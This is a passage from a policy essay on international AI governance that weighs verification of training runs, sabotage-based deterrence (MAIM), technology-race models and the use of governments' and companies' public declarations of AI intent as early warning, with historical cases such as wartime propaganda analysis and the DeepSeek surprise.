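Banned research would be harder to find than banned training. A study Scher cites found that about half of the algorithmic improvements behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. For many ideas, though, researchers need larger experiments to learn whether they work at scale, and those experiments are easier to detect.

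For research, then, it may be more useful to know who the researchers are. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people could contribute to the most advanced AI. Companies that announce they are building superintelligence tell intelligence agencies which organisations to watch. If companies stopped announcing this, agencies would have to identify them from job advertisements, publications and informers.

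Verification can be useful without catching everything. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that a race to superintelligence is so dangerous that each state would rather hold back, provided it believes the other is doing the same. Suppose each state gets 10 if both hold back, 1 if both race, 2 if it races alone, and 0 if it holds back alone. Restraint is then the better choice as long as the chance that the rival is complying is above one in nine.

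If mutual restraint were worth only 3, the state would need to be more than 50 percent confident that its rival would hold back. If mutual restraint were still worth 10 but racing alone were worth 12, even complete confidence in the rival would not be enough, and only the fear of being caught could restrain the state. MAIM's supporters have reason to worry about this last case because they think superintelligence might bring total dominance.

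### Why purpose is hard to see

A datacenter threatens a rival only if its owner uses it in certain ways, whereas an intercontinental missile is a threat whatever its owner says about it. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the Kreps and colleagues volume, attribute this difference to how easily outsiders can distinguish a technology's military and civilian forms and how deeply the technology is integrated into the economy and the armed forces.

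Arms control is easiest when a technology is distinctive and separate from other technologies. Inspectors then need to see very little, and what they see reveals few other secrets. Nuclear power comes close to this, since a visit to a reactor reveals almost nothing about a country's tanks or aircraft. Biotechnology is neither distinctive nor separate. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) notes that a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and that the factory around it may be full of legitimate trade secrets.

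Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the "dead zone" for arms control, where military and civilian uses look alike and are so intertwined that inspectors cannot check one without learning about the other.

Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would first check whether chips are training new models or running existing ones. That would help them catch a forbidden training run. But AI systems that do research are existing models too, and much of the time their computing may look like a chatbot's. To tell them apart, inspectors might have to read what the models write. Scher lists this as a possible method, though few companies would want a foreign government reading their models' output.

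A government's stated purpose is harder to check for AI than for missiles, but it also matters more, because it may be the only direct evidence of purpose that a rival has before inspectors gain access.

*The Manhattan Trap* is more hopeful about verification for superintelligence than for AI in general. It expects a superintelligence project to need the largest datacenters and identifiable chips, and to stay separate from the rest of the economy until it succeeds. States could protect other secrets by keeping military computing elsewhere. The argument would be weaker if companies built superintelligence in the same datacenters that served their customers. *The Manhattan Trap* also concedes that the project would be harder to recognise if developers could spread training across many sites or do it with much less computing.

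States can choose to make military and civilian uses of a technology easier to tell apart. Vaynman and Volpe point out that in the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s, they had put missiles in remote underground silos to protect them from attack, while space rockets stayed above ground. Governments could similarly keep military AI on separate hardware and isolated networks. If a rule confined automated AI research to separate sites, its location would be evidence of its purpose even if officials said nothing about it, but the rule would also show saboteurs where to strike.

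### Openness that exposes a state to attack

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that rivals sign few agreements, even though arming is so expensive, because monitoring must reveal enough to prove that a state is complying but not enough to make it vulnerable, as *The Manhattan Trap* summarises. If the rival needs to see more than the state can safely show, no agreement is possible, even when both would prefer one.

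According to Daley, inspectors who checked the size of a training run could learn much else, including how quickly a state can mobilise its computing, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work. This information could help a rival that is threatening sabotage choose its targets.

Suppose a state that refuses inspections faces a 25 percent chance of an attack that would do 100 units of harm, an expected loss of 25. If it admits inspectors, the chance falls to 10 percent, but an attack would do 160 units of harm because the attacker would know the layout. That lowers the expected loss to 16, so inspections are worthwhile if the commercial and military secrets they expose are worth less than 9. If inspections reduced the chance of attack only to 18 percent, the expected loss would be almost 29, and the state would be safer refusing them even if it had no other secrets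 to lose.

Better monitoring technology may not solve this problem. The AI tools that help inspectors detect a forbidden training run could also help them infer a laboratory's schedule from harmless-looking records, including some they collected years earlier. Daley describes a feedback loop in which a state that fears such inferences provides less data, its rival becomes less certain and demands more access, and the demand increases the first state's fear. Silence about goals could start the same loop by giving the rival another reason to ask for access.

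Governments also disagree about how much certainty they need. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley notes that neither number came from a seismologist. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections.

Daley proposes "filterability" as a remedy, meaning that the monitoring system separates proof of compliance from everything else and lets the inspected state confirm what inspectors collected and kept. The cable-tapping design is one attempt at something similar, but in Daley's view, no one has proven that any such system could withstand a hostile government.

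States might find it easier to agree to warn each other about AI development than to limit it. Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would tell each other in advance about any training run above a certain size and let the other monitor it, while both continued to develop AI. Such an agreement would suit rivals who expect any lead to be temporary, because they would lose more from being surprised than they would gain from secrecy. A state that expected a lead to bring permanent dominance would have little reason to join, and MAIM assumes that states may expect this.

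### The dispute over MAIM

MAIM works only if rivals can see each other's progress well enough to know when to interfere. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers, doubts that they can. Intelligence agencies would naturally watch chips, datacenters and computing power, but AI can also advance through better algorithms, new model architectures and more efficient use of data. DeepSeek's R1 model, Arnold's example, surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations in January 2025, although the company had made little effort to hide its research.

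Arnold also worries that a breakthrough could come faster than agencies can report it, and that there are too many laboratories to watch. Spying can make matters worse, because an agent who measures a rival's progress can also steal it. A state might miss a real bid for superintelligence or sabotage a harmless project. The threat of sabotage gives each side another reason to understate its progress, which makes both mistakes more likely.

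*Superintelligence Strategy* expects the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the MIRI draft agreement, finds this circular. In its critique of MAIM, MIRI argues that a state cannot credibly threaten to respond to an activity it cannot see, and it may need inspections to see it.

A state could avoid this circularity by threatening targets it can already see, such as ordinary datacenters or sites unrelated to AI. Abecassis considers this a form of blackmail that the threatened states would have reason to resist, and warns that any transparency they granted under pressure would need very careful checking.

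Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a problem for any race to superintelligence. Rivals would spy on each other, misjudge each other and consider sabotage even if nobody had proposed MAIM. They also think governments will not hurry to accept inspections without a strong reason, and that the threat of sabotage provides one. Deterrence could begin with spying and develop into formal verification as the two sides learned what they needed to know.

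This answers part of the circularity argument. A rival can make a threat without perfect information, and Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI laboratories as remarkably lax. If spies can already learn roughly what a laboratory is doing, the rival can use that knowledge to press for inspections that reveal more. But the threat might also lead laboratories to improve their security before governments accept inspectors, and the rival would then know less than when it started.

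The reply is weaker against Arnold's point about understatement. Many pressures in an AI race encourage boasting, but the threat of sabotage is a specific reason to understate. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right that states would make such threats anyway, MAIM is not solely to blame for the resulting secrecy. But a government deciding whether to issue an explicit threat still has to consider how much secrecy it would add.

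Mueller's work suggests that states cannot easily avoid a trade-off between protecting themselves and reassuring rivals. Concealment is a standard defence against preventive attack but makes it harder to reassure a rival, while transparency reassures the rival but can also help it attack. Mueller mentions that a state could deliberately leave its AI infrastructure vulnerable to prove its peaceful intentions, though this works only if the rival believes it could do enough damage to deter misbehaviour.

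A government can also make its program resilient instead of hiding it, and Mueller thinks many ways of doing this would pose little threat to others. A state that could quickly rebuild a lost datacenter might let inspectors see its datacenters without much fear. Resilience would preserve more transparency than concealment, but it would also weaken MAIM, which needs AI projects to remain easy to sabotage.

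### Is it safer to know?

The argument against silence so far depends on rivals being safer when they know more about each other. Sarah Kreps makes the strongest case for this in the first essay of the RAND volume. She expects the most dangerous period to be the one before AGI arrives, when governments know that something important is coming but cannot judge each other's abilities, intentions or limits. A state may then mistake a defensive measure for an offensive one and respond in kind. She compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

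Kreps proposes moderate transparency to reduce the danger, such as published test results and visible computing use, without full inspections. Rapid progress might even be stabilising if rivals could track it. But Kreps acknowledges a prisoner's dilemma, since a state that is open while its rival is secretive may be at a disadvantage.

Some mathematical models of technology races support the opposite conclusion. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster for everyone.

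Suppose there are two teams, their capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, and each considers the other's victory as bad as a disaster. In equilibrium, the risk depends on what they know:

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Neither team's capability | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 42% |

A team that knows neither team's capability gains too little from cutting safety to make it worthwhile, because the difference in capability will probably decide the race anyway. When both capabilities are known, the leading team can be only as safe as its lead is large. Its AI has a 90 percent chance of causing a disaster if the lead is 0.1, and the team takes no risk if the lead is 1 or more.

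In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager explored a similar model and found that rivals take more risks when they discover that they are evenly matched, but fewer when they discover a wide gap. The United States and China look closer to evenly matched. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months.

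Kreps fears that governments will misread each other and fight, while the modellers are concerned with developers who neglect safety to win. More openness could reduce the risk of war while increasing the risk of an accident.

The two models deal with information about progress, though, and verification can provide information about compliance instead. An inspector could confirm that a state was staying below an agreed limit without revealing how capable its AI systems were, which is what Daley's filterability is meant to achieve. The models also don't cover information about goals, because they assume every team is already racing. A team that knew it had no competitor would have no reason to cut safety, so a government that is not seeking superintelligence could reduce the danger by convincing its rivals of that. It gives up that chance if it says nothing about its goals.

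## How much warning do declarations of intent give?

When a government declares its AI goals, its rivals need only translate the statement to get a warning, sometimes before there are any facilities to photograph. The US-China commission's 2024 call for a race to AGI came at that early stage. Analysts who know what an organisation wants can also decide which of its otherwise ambiguous buildings, budgets and researchers to study first.

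### Declarations compared with other sources

| Source | What it takes to collect | How early it can warn | Common errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Readers, translators and an archive of past statements | Years before construction | Boasts cause false alarms, and silent programs escape notice |
| Satellite images | Satellites and trained interpreters | Once construction starts | Small sites escape notice, and the purpose stays unclear |
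| Chip tracking | Records from manufacturers and customs | Once a buyer orders chips | Smuggled chips escape notice, and analysts can misread a stockpile |
| Espionage | Years of recruiting or hacking | Before construction, with a source in the right place | False information, and no coverage where there is no source |

Error rates are mostly guesswork. The satellite test and chip counts described earlier give only a rough idea of what those methods miss. Nobody outside the intelligence agencies knows how much spies miss, and bids for superintelligence have been too few for anyone to calculate an error rate for declarations.

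Spying also risks escalation in a way that reading a rival's published plans does not. Arnold notes in an AI Frontiers essay that botched spy missions nearly caused dangerous escalation during the Cold War. Arnold also thinks Chinese AI laboratories are probably harder to infiltrate than Western ones, which makes published material more valuable to American analysts. Companies may publish papers describing better algorithms, which satellites cannot detect the way they can detect cooling towers.

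A state can stop declaring its intentions whenever it likes, so declarations are most useful alongside other sources. Their value depends on how much they should change an analyst's mind.

### What a declaration adds

Imagine a hundred large AI programs, of which 10 are bids for dominance. As in the earlier example, 80 percent of the bidders declare this aim, and so do 20 percent of the others. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a program is a bid once it has made a declaration:

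odds afterwards = odds before × (share of bidders who declare ÷ share of others who declare)

Here a declaration multiplies the odds by 80 ÷ 20 = 4, which gives the 31 percent found earlier. If 60 percent of the others boasted, the multiplier would fall to 1.33 and the probability to about 13 percent. If 80 percent did, a declaration would carry no information.

How likely a program is to be a bid after a declaration also depends on how likely it seemed beforehand. If a program had only a 1 percent chance of being a bid, perhaps because it owned few chips, a declaration with a multiplier of 4 would raise that to about 4 percent. The same declaration would raise a 40 percent chance to about 73 percent.

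Now suppose analysts can investigate a program's budget, hiring and power supply. The investigation produces a worrying result for 90 percent of real bids and 10 percent of other programs, regardless of what each has declared.

| | 20% of the others boast | 60% of the others boast |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that declare | 8 bids and 18 others | 8 bids and 54 others |
| Chance that a declared program is a bid | 31% | 13% |
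| Chance that a silent program is a bid | 3% | 5% |
| Declared program, after a worrying result | 80% | 57% |
| Silent program, after a worrying result | 20% | 33% |

With moderate boasting, the same worrying result means an 80 percent chance of a bid if the program has declared its aim and a 20 percent chance if it has not. An analyst who ignored declarations would put both programs at 50 percent.

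Declarations also help analysts choose which programs to investigate. Analysts who can investigate only 26 programs would expect to cover two or three of the ten bids if they chose at random. If they investigated the 26 programs that had declared, they would cover eight. With heavy boasting, 62 programs declare, so 26 investigations chosen from among them would cover only three or four bids, barely more than random selection from all programs would.

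In either case, two of the ten bidders never declare. An agency that investigated only declared programs would never look at those two, so it would need to reserve some analysts for bidders that don't declare.

### Could a declaration justify an attack?

A closer look is easy to justify whether 31 percent or only 13 percent of the programs with a declared aim are real bids, because it takes little effort and does no harm if the program is innocent. An attack is harder to justify. With moderate boasting, a government that attacked every program with a declared aim would hit 18 innocent programs to stop eight bids. It would come out ahead only if it considered a successful bid more than 2.25 times as harmful as an attack on an innocent program. With heavy boasting, it would hit 54 innocent programs to stop the same eight bids, and the ratio would have to exceed 6.75.

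Someone who expects superintelligence to bring permanent dominance might accept either ratio. But the comparison leaves out the option of investigating first. If the government attacked only those declared programs where an investigation also produced a worrying result, it would hit about two innocent programs instead of 18 and still stop seven of the eight declared bids. Attacking on the declaration alone makes sense only if there is no time to investigate. There will usually be time, since declarations are valuable largely because they come early. A very early declaration may even come before there is anything to attack.

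These calculations also assume that every attack succeeds and nobody retaliates. Dropping either assumption makes an attack harder to justify. Even when a worrying result puts the probability at 80 percent, an attack still has a one in five chance of hitting an ordinary business.

### How accurate were wartime propaganda analysts?

The best test of reading intentions from public statements comes from the Second World War. In 1941 the United States set up what became the Foreign Broadcast Information Service (FBIS), part of the Federal Communications Commission, to listen to foreign radio. Its staff numbered several hundred, fewer than at the other wartime intelligence agencies, according to Mercado's *FBIS Against the Axis, 1941-1945*. An official in one of those agencies called Japanese broadcasts the most extensive single source on events in Japan and its occupied territories.

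FBIS published its first analytic report on 6 December 1941. Its analysts noted that Japanese radio had become more hostile and that, unlike in earlier periods of tension, Tokyo was making no appeals for peace. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor the next day. The analysts had read the mood correctly, but their report gave very little notice, and the broadcasts had not revealed when or where Japan would attack.

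Alexander George, one of the wartime analysts, later compared their inferences with captured German documents, especially the diaries of the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels. George's *Prediction of Political Action by Means of Propaganda Analysis* (1956) examined how the analysts had tried to foresee German initiatives, and a full study followed as a book in 1959. The analysts had been right 81 percent of the time, according to the CIA's *Research on Propaganda Analysis Methodology* (1988), a memo by an FBIS officer who had spent two years studying the service's methods.

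The analysts inferred from the content of a broadcast what Goebbels wanted the audience to believe. They then worked back to what German leaders must have expected, intended or suffered for the broadcast to make sense. An early FBIS manager explained the idea to Congress with the example of a boy who comes home from a fight. When his parents ask who won, he complains that the other boy cheated, so they know he lost.

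British analysts used this method to study German hints about a secret weapon. They assumed that Goebbels would not deliberately mislead the German public about an increase in German power, so they concluded that the weapon was real. They also assumed that he would not promise retaliation more than three months ahead, for fear of disappointing people, and used this to estimate when Germany expected to use the weapon. The weapon was the V-1 flying bomb, which first hit London in June 1944.

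The method failed when analysts were looking for the wrong signs. In 1942 nobody had told the American analysts to look for German worries about North Africa, so they kept looking for signs that Germany expected a landing in northern Europe. The Allies landed in North Africa that November. The CIA's book review *Propaganda Analysis, by Alexander L. George* describes both cases and says that George discussed at length the possibility that leaders planning a surprise would choose not to prepare their public for it.

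The 81 percent figure covers only the inferences that George could score, and the others may have been less accurate. It also combines judgements about morale and expectations with predictions of military action. George measured how often the analysts' conclusions were right, so analysts who mostly concluded that nothing was about to change could have scored well while missing every surprise. The figure is not comparable to the 80 percent in the Bayesian example, which is the share of bidders who declare their aim.

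The 1988 memo illustrates the problem with Chinese warnings. In 1971 China's foreign ministry issued its 496th "serious warning" about American aircraft in Chinese airspace. Retaliation had not followed any of the previous 495, which went back to 1958. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule of thumb for such runs, puts the chance that it would follow the 496th at 1 in 497. But in December 1978, FBIS analysts checked their files and found that China was threatening Vietnam in words it had not used since its war with India in 1962. Chinese troops entered Vietnam two months later.

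The ministry had issued its routine warning so often without acting that, in Bayesian terms, another one barely changed the odds of action. The 1978 wording was rare, and China had last used it before a war. Likewise, a chief executive's monthly prediction of superintelligence should hardly change an analyst's estimate, but the first mention of it by a defence ministry that has always talked about productivity should change it a good deal. Noticing the difference requires a record of old statements, and keeping that record is the main burden of using declarations well.

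Wartime Germany was in some ways easier to analyze than a modern AI program, because one ministry controlled its media and it made broadcasts every day. AI companies and government departments speak separately and often disagree. FBIS dealt with multiple speakers partly by ranking them by authority, so that a leader's speech counted for more than a commentator's remark. It also treated silences and omissions as evidence, which could help when a government suddenly stops mentioning a goal.

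Governments go on making revealing statements even when they know that foreign analysts are listening. The memo suggests an explanation based on the psychologist Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people try to keep their words and actions consistent. A more practical reason is that a government has to explain its policy to the officials who will carry it out, as China did with national strategic integration.

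### How leaders and intelligence services weigh words

Accurate analysis is of little use if the people who receive it trust something else. For *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo used more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to study what governments relied on when judging an adversary's long-term intentions. Her cases were Britain's view of Nazi Germany before the Second World War and the Carter and Reagan administrations' views of the Soviet Union.

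Intelligence services judged intentions mainly by weapons. American analysts treated Soviet military strength as the best guide to Soviet aims, and British military chiefs did much the same with Germany. In April 1938 the chiefs calculated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942, more than two years after it invaded Poland. Yarhi-Milo attributes this habit partly to expertise, since agencies spend most of their effort counting forces and use what they know best. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, admitted that intelligence is "much better at counting heads than divining what is going on inside them".

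Political leaders relied more on personal impressions and private assurances, which economists would call cheap talk. Neville Chamberlain met Hitler in September 1938 and came away believing that he "could be relied upon when he had given his word". Six months later Hitler broke his word by occupying the rest of Czechoslovakia. But Reagan's meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev helped convince him by mid-1988 that Soviet aims had changed, a conclusion that did not appear in American intelligence estimates until about a year later.

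In April 1934 Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, urged colleagues to "listen to the Germans themselves", meaning the speeches, broadcasts, books and school lessons in which the Nazi government addressed its own people. By mid-1934 he had concluded that Hitler meant to overturn the order in Eastern Europe soon, while the military chiefs still thought Germany too weak to risk a war with Britain. These public statements gave Vansittart about five years' warning.

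Chamberlain judged German intentions by what Hitler told him in private, while Vansittart judged them by what the regime told Germans. A government can flatter a foreign visitor without harming its own plans, but if it misleads its own officials and teachers about its goals, they will prepare for the wrong thing. That is a reason to give more weight to an AI strategy written for a country's own ministries than to a reassurance delivered at a summit.

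Vansittart's success is weaker evidence than it looks, because historians remember the official who took Hitler at his word, not the many who took empty boasts seriously in other decades. Vansittart had also been suspicious of Germany from the start, and Yarhi-Milo finds that suspicious officials were generally quicker to see hostile intent. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, Carter decided that it was expansionist, while his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, still saw it as merely opportunistic. Yarhi-Milo does not try to establish which observers were right.

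Such disagreements can persist even when both sides apply Bayes' rule correctly. Suppose two analysts agree that a program has a 10 percent chance of being a bid, and that 80 percent of bidders declare their aim. One thinks that only 5 percent of other programs would declare the same aim, and the other thinks 70 percent would. After the same declaration, the first puts the chance of a bid at 64 percent and the second at 11 percent. A government that wants to use declarations as warnings therefore needs some record of how often they have proved false, or its conclusions will depend on which analyst it asks.

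### Saudi Arabia's conditional warning

On 15 March 2018 the Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, told CBS News that Saudi Arabia did not want a nuclear bomb, but that "if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, we will follow suit as soon as possible". The foreign minister, Adel al-Jubeir, made a similar statement that May. He had refused to answer the same question either way in 2016 (Reif, 2018, *Saudi Arabia Threatens to Seek Nuclear Weapons*).

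The warning came very early. Saudi Arabia had no nuclear power plants at the time, though it planned to build 16 reactors over the next 20 to 25 years, so satellite images would have shown little. The statement was also conditional, so other governments knew which event to watch for. They could try to prevent that event by restraining Iran, or make it harder for Saudi Arabia to respond to it.

Washington could do the second through an agreement it was negotiating to share civilian nuclear technology with Saudi Arabia. The main dispute was whether the Saudis would give up enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel, either of which can produce material for a bomb. On 24 May the US secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, told senators that the administration wanted the agreement to rule out enrichment. Members of both parties were already pressing for such a ban. Nobody threatened to attack Saudi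 Arabia, and the administration did not publicly condemn the statements.

The dispute over enrichment predated the interview, and Saudi Arabia had long resisted a ban, so the interview doesn't explain the American demand. The crown prince may also have been trying to frighten Washington into a harder line on Iran. But even if the threat was a bargaining tool, it gave senators better information for deciding whether to allow Saudi enrichment.

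American officials still had to decide how to respond to the warning. The US energy secretary, Rick Perry, argued that if Washington insisted on strict terms, Saudi Arabia would buy its reactors from Russia or China, which would ask for weaker safeguards. The early declaration gave officials time to debate this before Saudi Arabia had an enrichment plant.

A conditional declaration about AI could work the same way. If a government announced that it would automate AI research as soon as a rival did, other governments would know that one such project might trigger a second. They could propose mutual limits before either project began, and would have no reason to treat the statement as proof that a bid was under way.

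### Why DeepSeek still surprised Washington

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and its R1 model the following month. Investors panicked, and Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value on 27 January 2025 (Mok, *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*). The Trump administration seemed as surprised as the markets (Meyer 2025, *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*). Days earlier, the president had announced a $500 billion private investment in American AI infrastructure.

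DeepSeek was open about its goal. In 2023, the year it was founded, Chinese newspapers and magazines profiled the company, reporting that it was pursuing AGI and even giving the size of its new office. The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'* lists these clues and adds that the American research firm SemiAnalysis had written about the company several times. Some Pentagon employees had reportedly used its chatbot by the autumn of 2024. Institutional Investor's *Why DeepSeek's Models Blindsided U.S. Tech Illuminati and Market Whizzes* argues that the release should not have surprised anyone, because DeepSeek had been open about its research and ambitions.

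Analysts could learn from DeepSeek's stated goal what the company was attempting, but not whether or when it would succeed. Its models shocked people in January 2025 because they were so good for their reported cost. Even specialists had misjudged the gap between DeepSeek and its competitors. The Washington Times (2025) reports that OpenAI had told senior US officials it believed it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. DeepSeek's technical papers were better evidence of its ability than its talk of AGI, but understanding them required technical expertise as well as translation.

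Hindsight also makes the clues look clearer than they were. China has a huge technology industry, and many start-ups attract flattering press coverage and then achieve little. The Cipher Brief acknowledges that DeepSeek might have been very hard to find, but suggests a way to narrow the search. DeepSeek is based in Hangzhou, where the government was offering AI developers up to 250 million yuan (about $34 million) a year towards computing costs, the largest program of its kind in China. Analysts who followed published AI policy would have had a reason to look at companies there, and those who then read the local press would have found one that said it wanted AGI.

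The Cipher Brief blames priorities more than a lack of information. It argues that American intelligence agencies still concentrated on traditional military threats and that bureaucratic rules made it hard for their analysts to consult American technology companies. From the New World's *How DC Missed DeepSeek* claims that common knowledge among AI researchers takes about two years to reach Washington. Both are opinion pieces, and much of what the agencies knew remains classified, so some officials may have been less surprised than they admitted.

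FBIS had faced a similar problem decades earlier. According to the 1988 memo, conclusions that seemed obvious to its analysts often failed to persuade officials, who did not know the history that gave the words their meaning. If the same thing happened with DeepSeek, better satellites would not have helped much, because the warning was already public but had not reached anyone who both understood it and had the authority to respond.

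### Is a warning useful if nobody may attack?

Supporters of a firmer policy could object that studying declarations of intent achieves nothing unless a government is prepared to act on them. If a declaration can never justify force, an ambitious state can announce its plans and carry on, and its rivals gain only earlier notice of the danger. Britain had Vansittart's warning in 1934 and still went to war in 1939.

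Short of preventive war, Britain could have used that warning to rearm faster or seek firmer alliances, and five years was long enough for both. A government that reads a rival's alarming AI strategy can likewise take other steps before it considers sabotage, such as asking the rival to explain the plan, proposing limits, improving its own defences, and directing its satellites and spies to the right places. None of these steps requires certainty, so a probability of 13 or 31 percent is enough to start. They also give ambitious states less reason to stop declaring their aims than a threat of attack would.

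The objection is stronger later, when a rival has refused to answer questions and the investigation has produced worrying results. Diplomacy may then need a threat behind it. But by then the government has evidence about budgets, staff and facilities, and can base its threat on that instead of the original announcement.

India's nuclear tests in 1998 surprised Washington even though the ruling party's manifesto had given warning. Washington could have used that warning without threatening anyone, by taking the promise seriously and looking at the satellite pictures before the explosions instead of afterwards.

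## Can governments and AI companies afford to stay silent?

Declarations give early warning only while governments and companies keep making them. Under the earlier formula, those facing a threat stop declaring their ambitions once the added risk of attack outweighs the benefit of speaking. That benefit differs greatly among an elected government, a one-party state and a company that needs investors. The table lists some of the main declarations since 2017.

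| Date | Speaker | Declared aim or expectation | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | China's State Council | Make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030 | Ministries and local governments |
| 2023 | DeepSeek | Build AGI | Readers of the Chinese press |
| July 2025 | White House | Achieve and keep technological dominance | Technology companies and voters |
| August 2025 | China's State Council | Spread AI through the whole economy | Ministries and industry |
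| September 2025 | Alibaba | Build superintelligence | Investors and cloud customers |
| November 2025 | White House | Double the productivity of American research | Scientists and Congress |
| October 2026 | White House | Keep leading the world in "Super Intelligence" | The general public |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | Expects AI to double the pace of its own progress | Investors |

### Washington's audiences

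In July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI strategy, *America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025). In the foreword, President Trump calls it a national security imperative to secure "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025) describes the aim as AI supremacy in a race with China. A Chinese analyst looking for evidence of a bid for dominance would find it stated openly in the foreword.

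The Trump administration's AI Action Plan was probably written mainly for Americans. A day after releasing it, the administration published a collection of praise from the technology industry, *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), which quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, calling Trump America's "unique advantage". Dominance was a selling point for companies that wanted lighter regulation and more power plants. The plan does not mention a project to build superintelligence and use it against other states, and "technological dominance" could mean little more than a large market share.

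That November, Trump ordered the Department of Energy to start the Genesis Mission, a program to speed up science with AI. The order, printed in the Federal Register (2025), calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", echoing the congressional commission's proposal a year earlier. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) describes the same program in terms of research productivity and competitiveness. A foreign reader could reach opposite conclusions about the program depending on which document they read. The comparison with a bomb project conveys the program's importance to Congress and the public, but it doesn't make the program a weapons project.

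The administration's language became stronger still on 29 September 2026, when Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Compton (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that federal agencies are to prefer the new term, or "SI", in official documents and communications. Trump also asked Congress to write it into law.

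Five days later Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Its other members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the chairman of the consumer protection agency. Its stated purpose is to keep the United States ahead in Super Intelligence and improve Americans' lives. It will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, according to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by Fortune. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) reports that Trump did not specify the task force's powers or any actions it would take.

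A rival that reacted to the word "superintelligence" would now be reacting to every federal agency daily. An American official who writes about Super Intelligence may be describing a chatbot that helps people renew passports. If an order makes every program use the same word, whether or not the program is part of a bid for dominance, a rival learns nothing from the word. A Chinese translator also has to decide whether to translate it as the ordinary term for AI or as the much more alarming term for a machine that surpasses humans.

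This shows that a government can also make its aims harder to read by making more declarations, so that each one is less informative. If Washington secretly started a project to build AI far better than humans, the project could have the same label as everything else. Nothing suggests that the order was meant to do this, and it fits Trump's habit of rebranding things.

An American administration would find it hard to stay silent about its AI ambitions, because it has to persuade Congress to fund its programs, companies to join them and voters to accept the datacenters. Some of that persuasion can happen in closed sessions, as it does for intelligence budgets, but a president who wants credit for leading the world in AI has to claim it in public.

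### China's emphasis on using AI

China made the more ambitious declaration first. The State Council's 2017 plan aimed to match the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also set a 2030 target of more than 1 trillion yuan for the size of the core AI industry. Local governments needed such targets to know what Beijing would reward.

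More recent documents focus on adoption. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China should orient AI development towards applications. In August the State Council published guidelines for AI Plus, an initiative to put AI into research, industry, consumer products and public services. Its headline targets, which don't measure how close China is to AGI, are for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach more than 70 percent adoption by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030.

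Beijing might have chosen this wording to avoid alarming Washington, as it did when it dropped the name Made in China 2025. But the timing suggests MAIM was not the cause, since China's premier introduced AI Plus in the government's annual report in March 2024, a year before Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang published their proposal. China also never withdrew the 2030 target, and it has domestic reasons to care about adoption: a huge manufacturing industry that could use AI, weak consumer demand, and too few advanced chips to count on winning a race to train the largest models.

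The American and Chinese plans therefore differ more in subject than in openness. Beijing publishes a good deal about what it wants AI to do for the economy, and a foreign analyst who reads only those documents could conclude that it has no interest in superintelligence. That may be true, but Chinese leaders may also be undecided or keeping such discussions private.

Chinese companies are less restrained than their government. DeepSeek had spoken of AGI, but Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, went further at its annual technology conference in September 2025, saying that AGI was only a beginning and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence. Alibaba's shares rose by about 9 percent in Hong Kong that day. Wu had also promised to spend more than the 380 billion yuan already planned for AI infrastructure, so it's impossible to know how much of the rise was due to the goal. But the episode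 shows that investors give Chinese executives the same reason to declare such goals as they give American ones.

Beijing has so far let Chinese AI companies declare their ambitions. Judging by its gag order on Made in China 2025, it could stop them more easily than Washington could stop Anthropic or OpenAI.

### What a company has to tell investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement, called Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The form must describe the company's business and finances and the main risks to both. Investors can sue if the document contains an important false statement or leaves out a fact they needed to avoid being misled, which makes it more credible than an interview with the chief executive.

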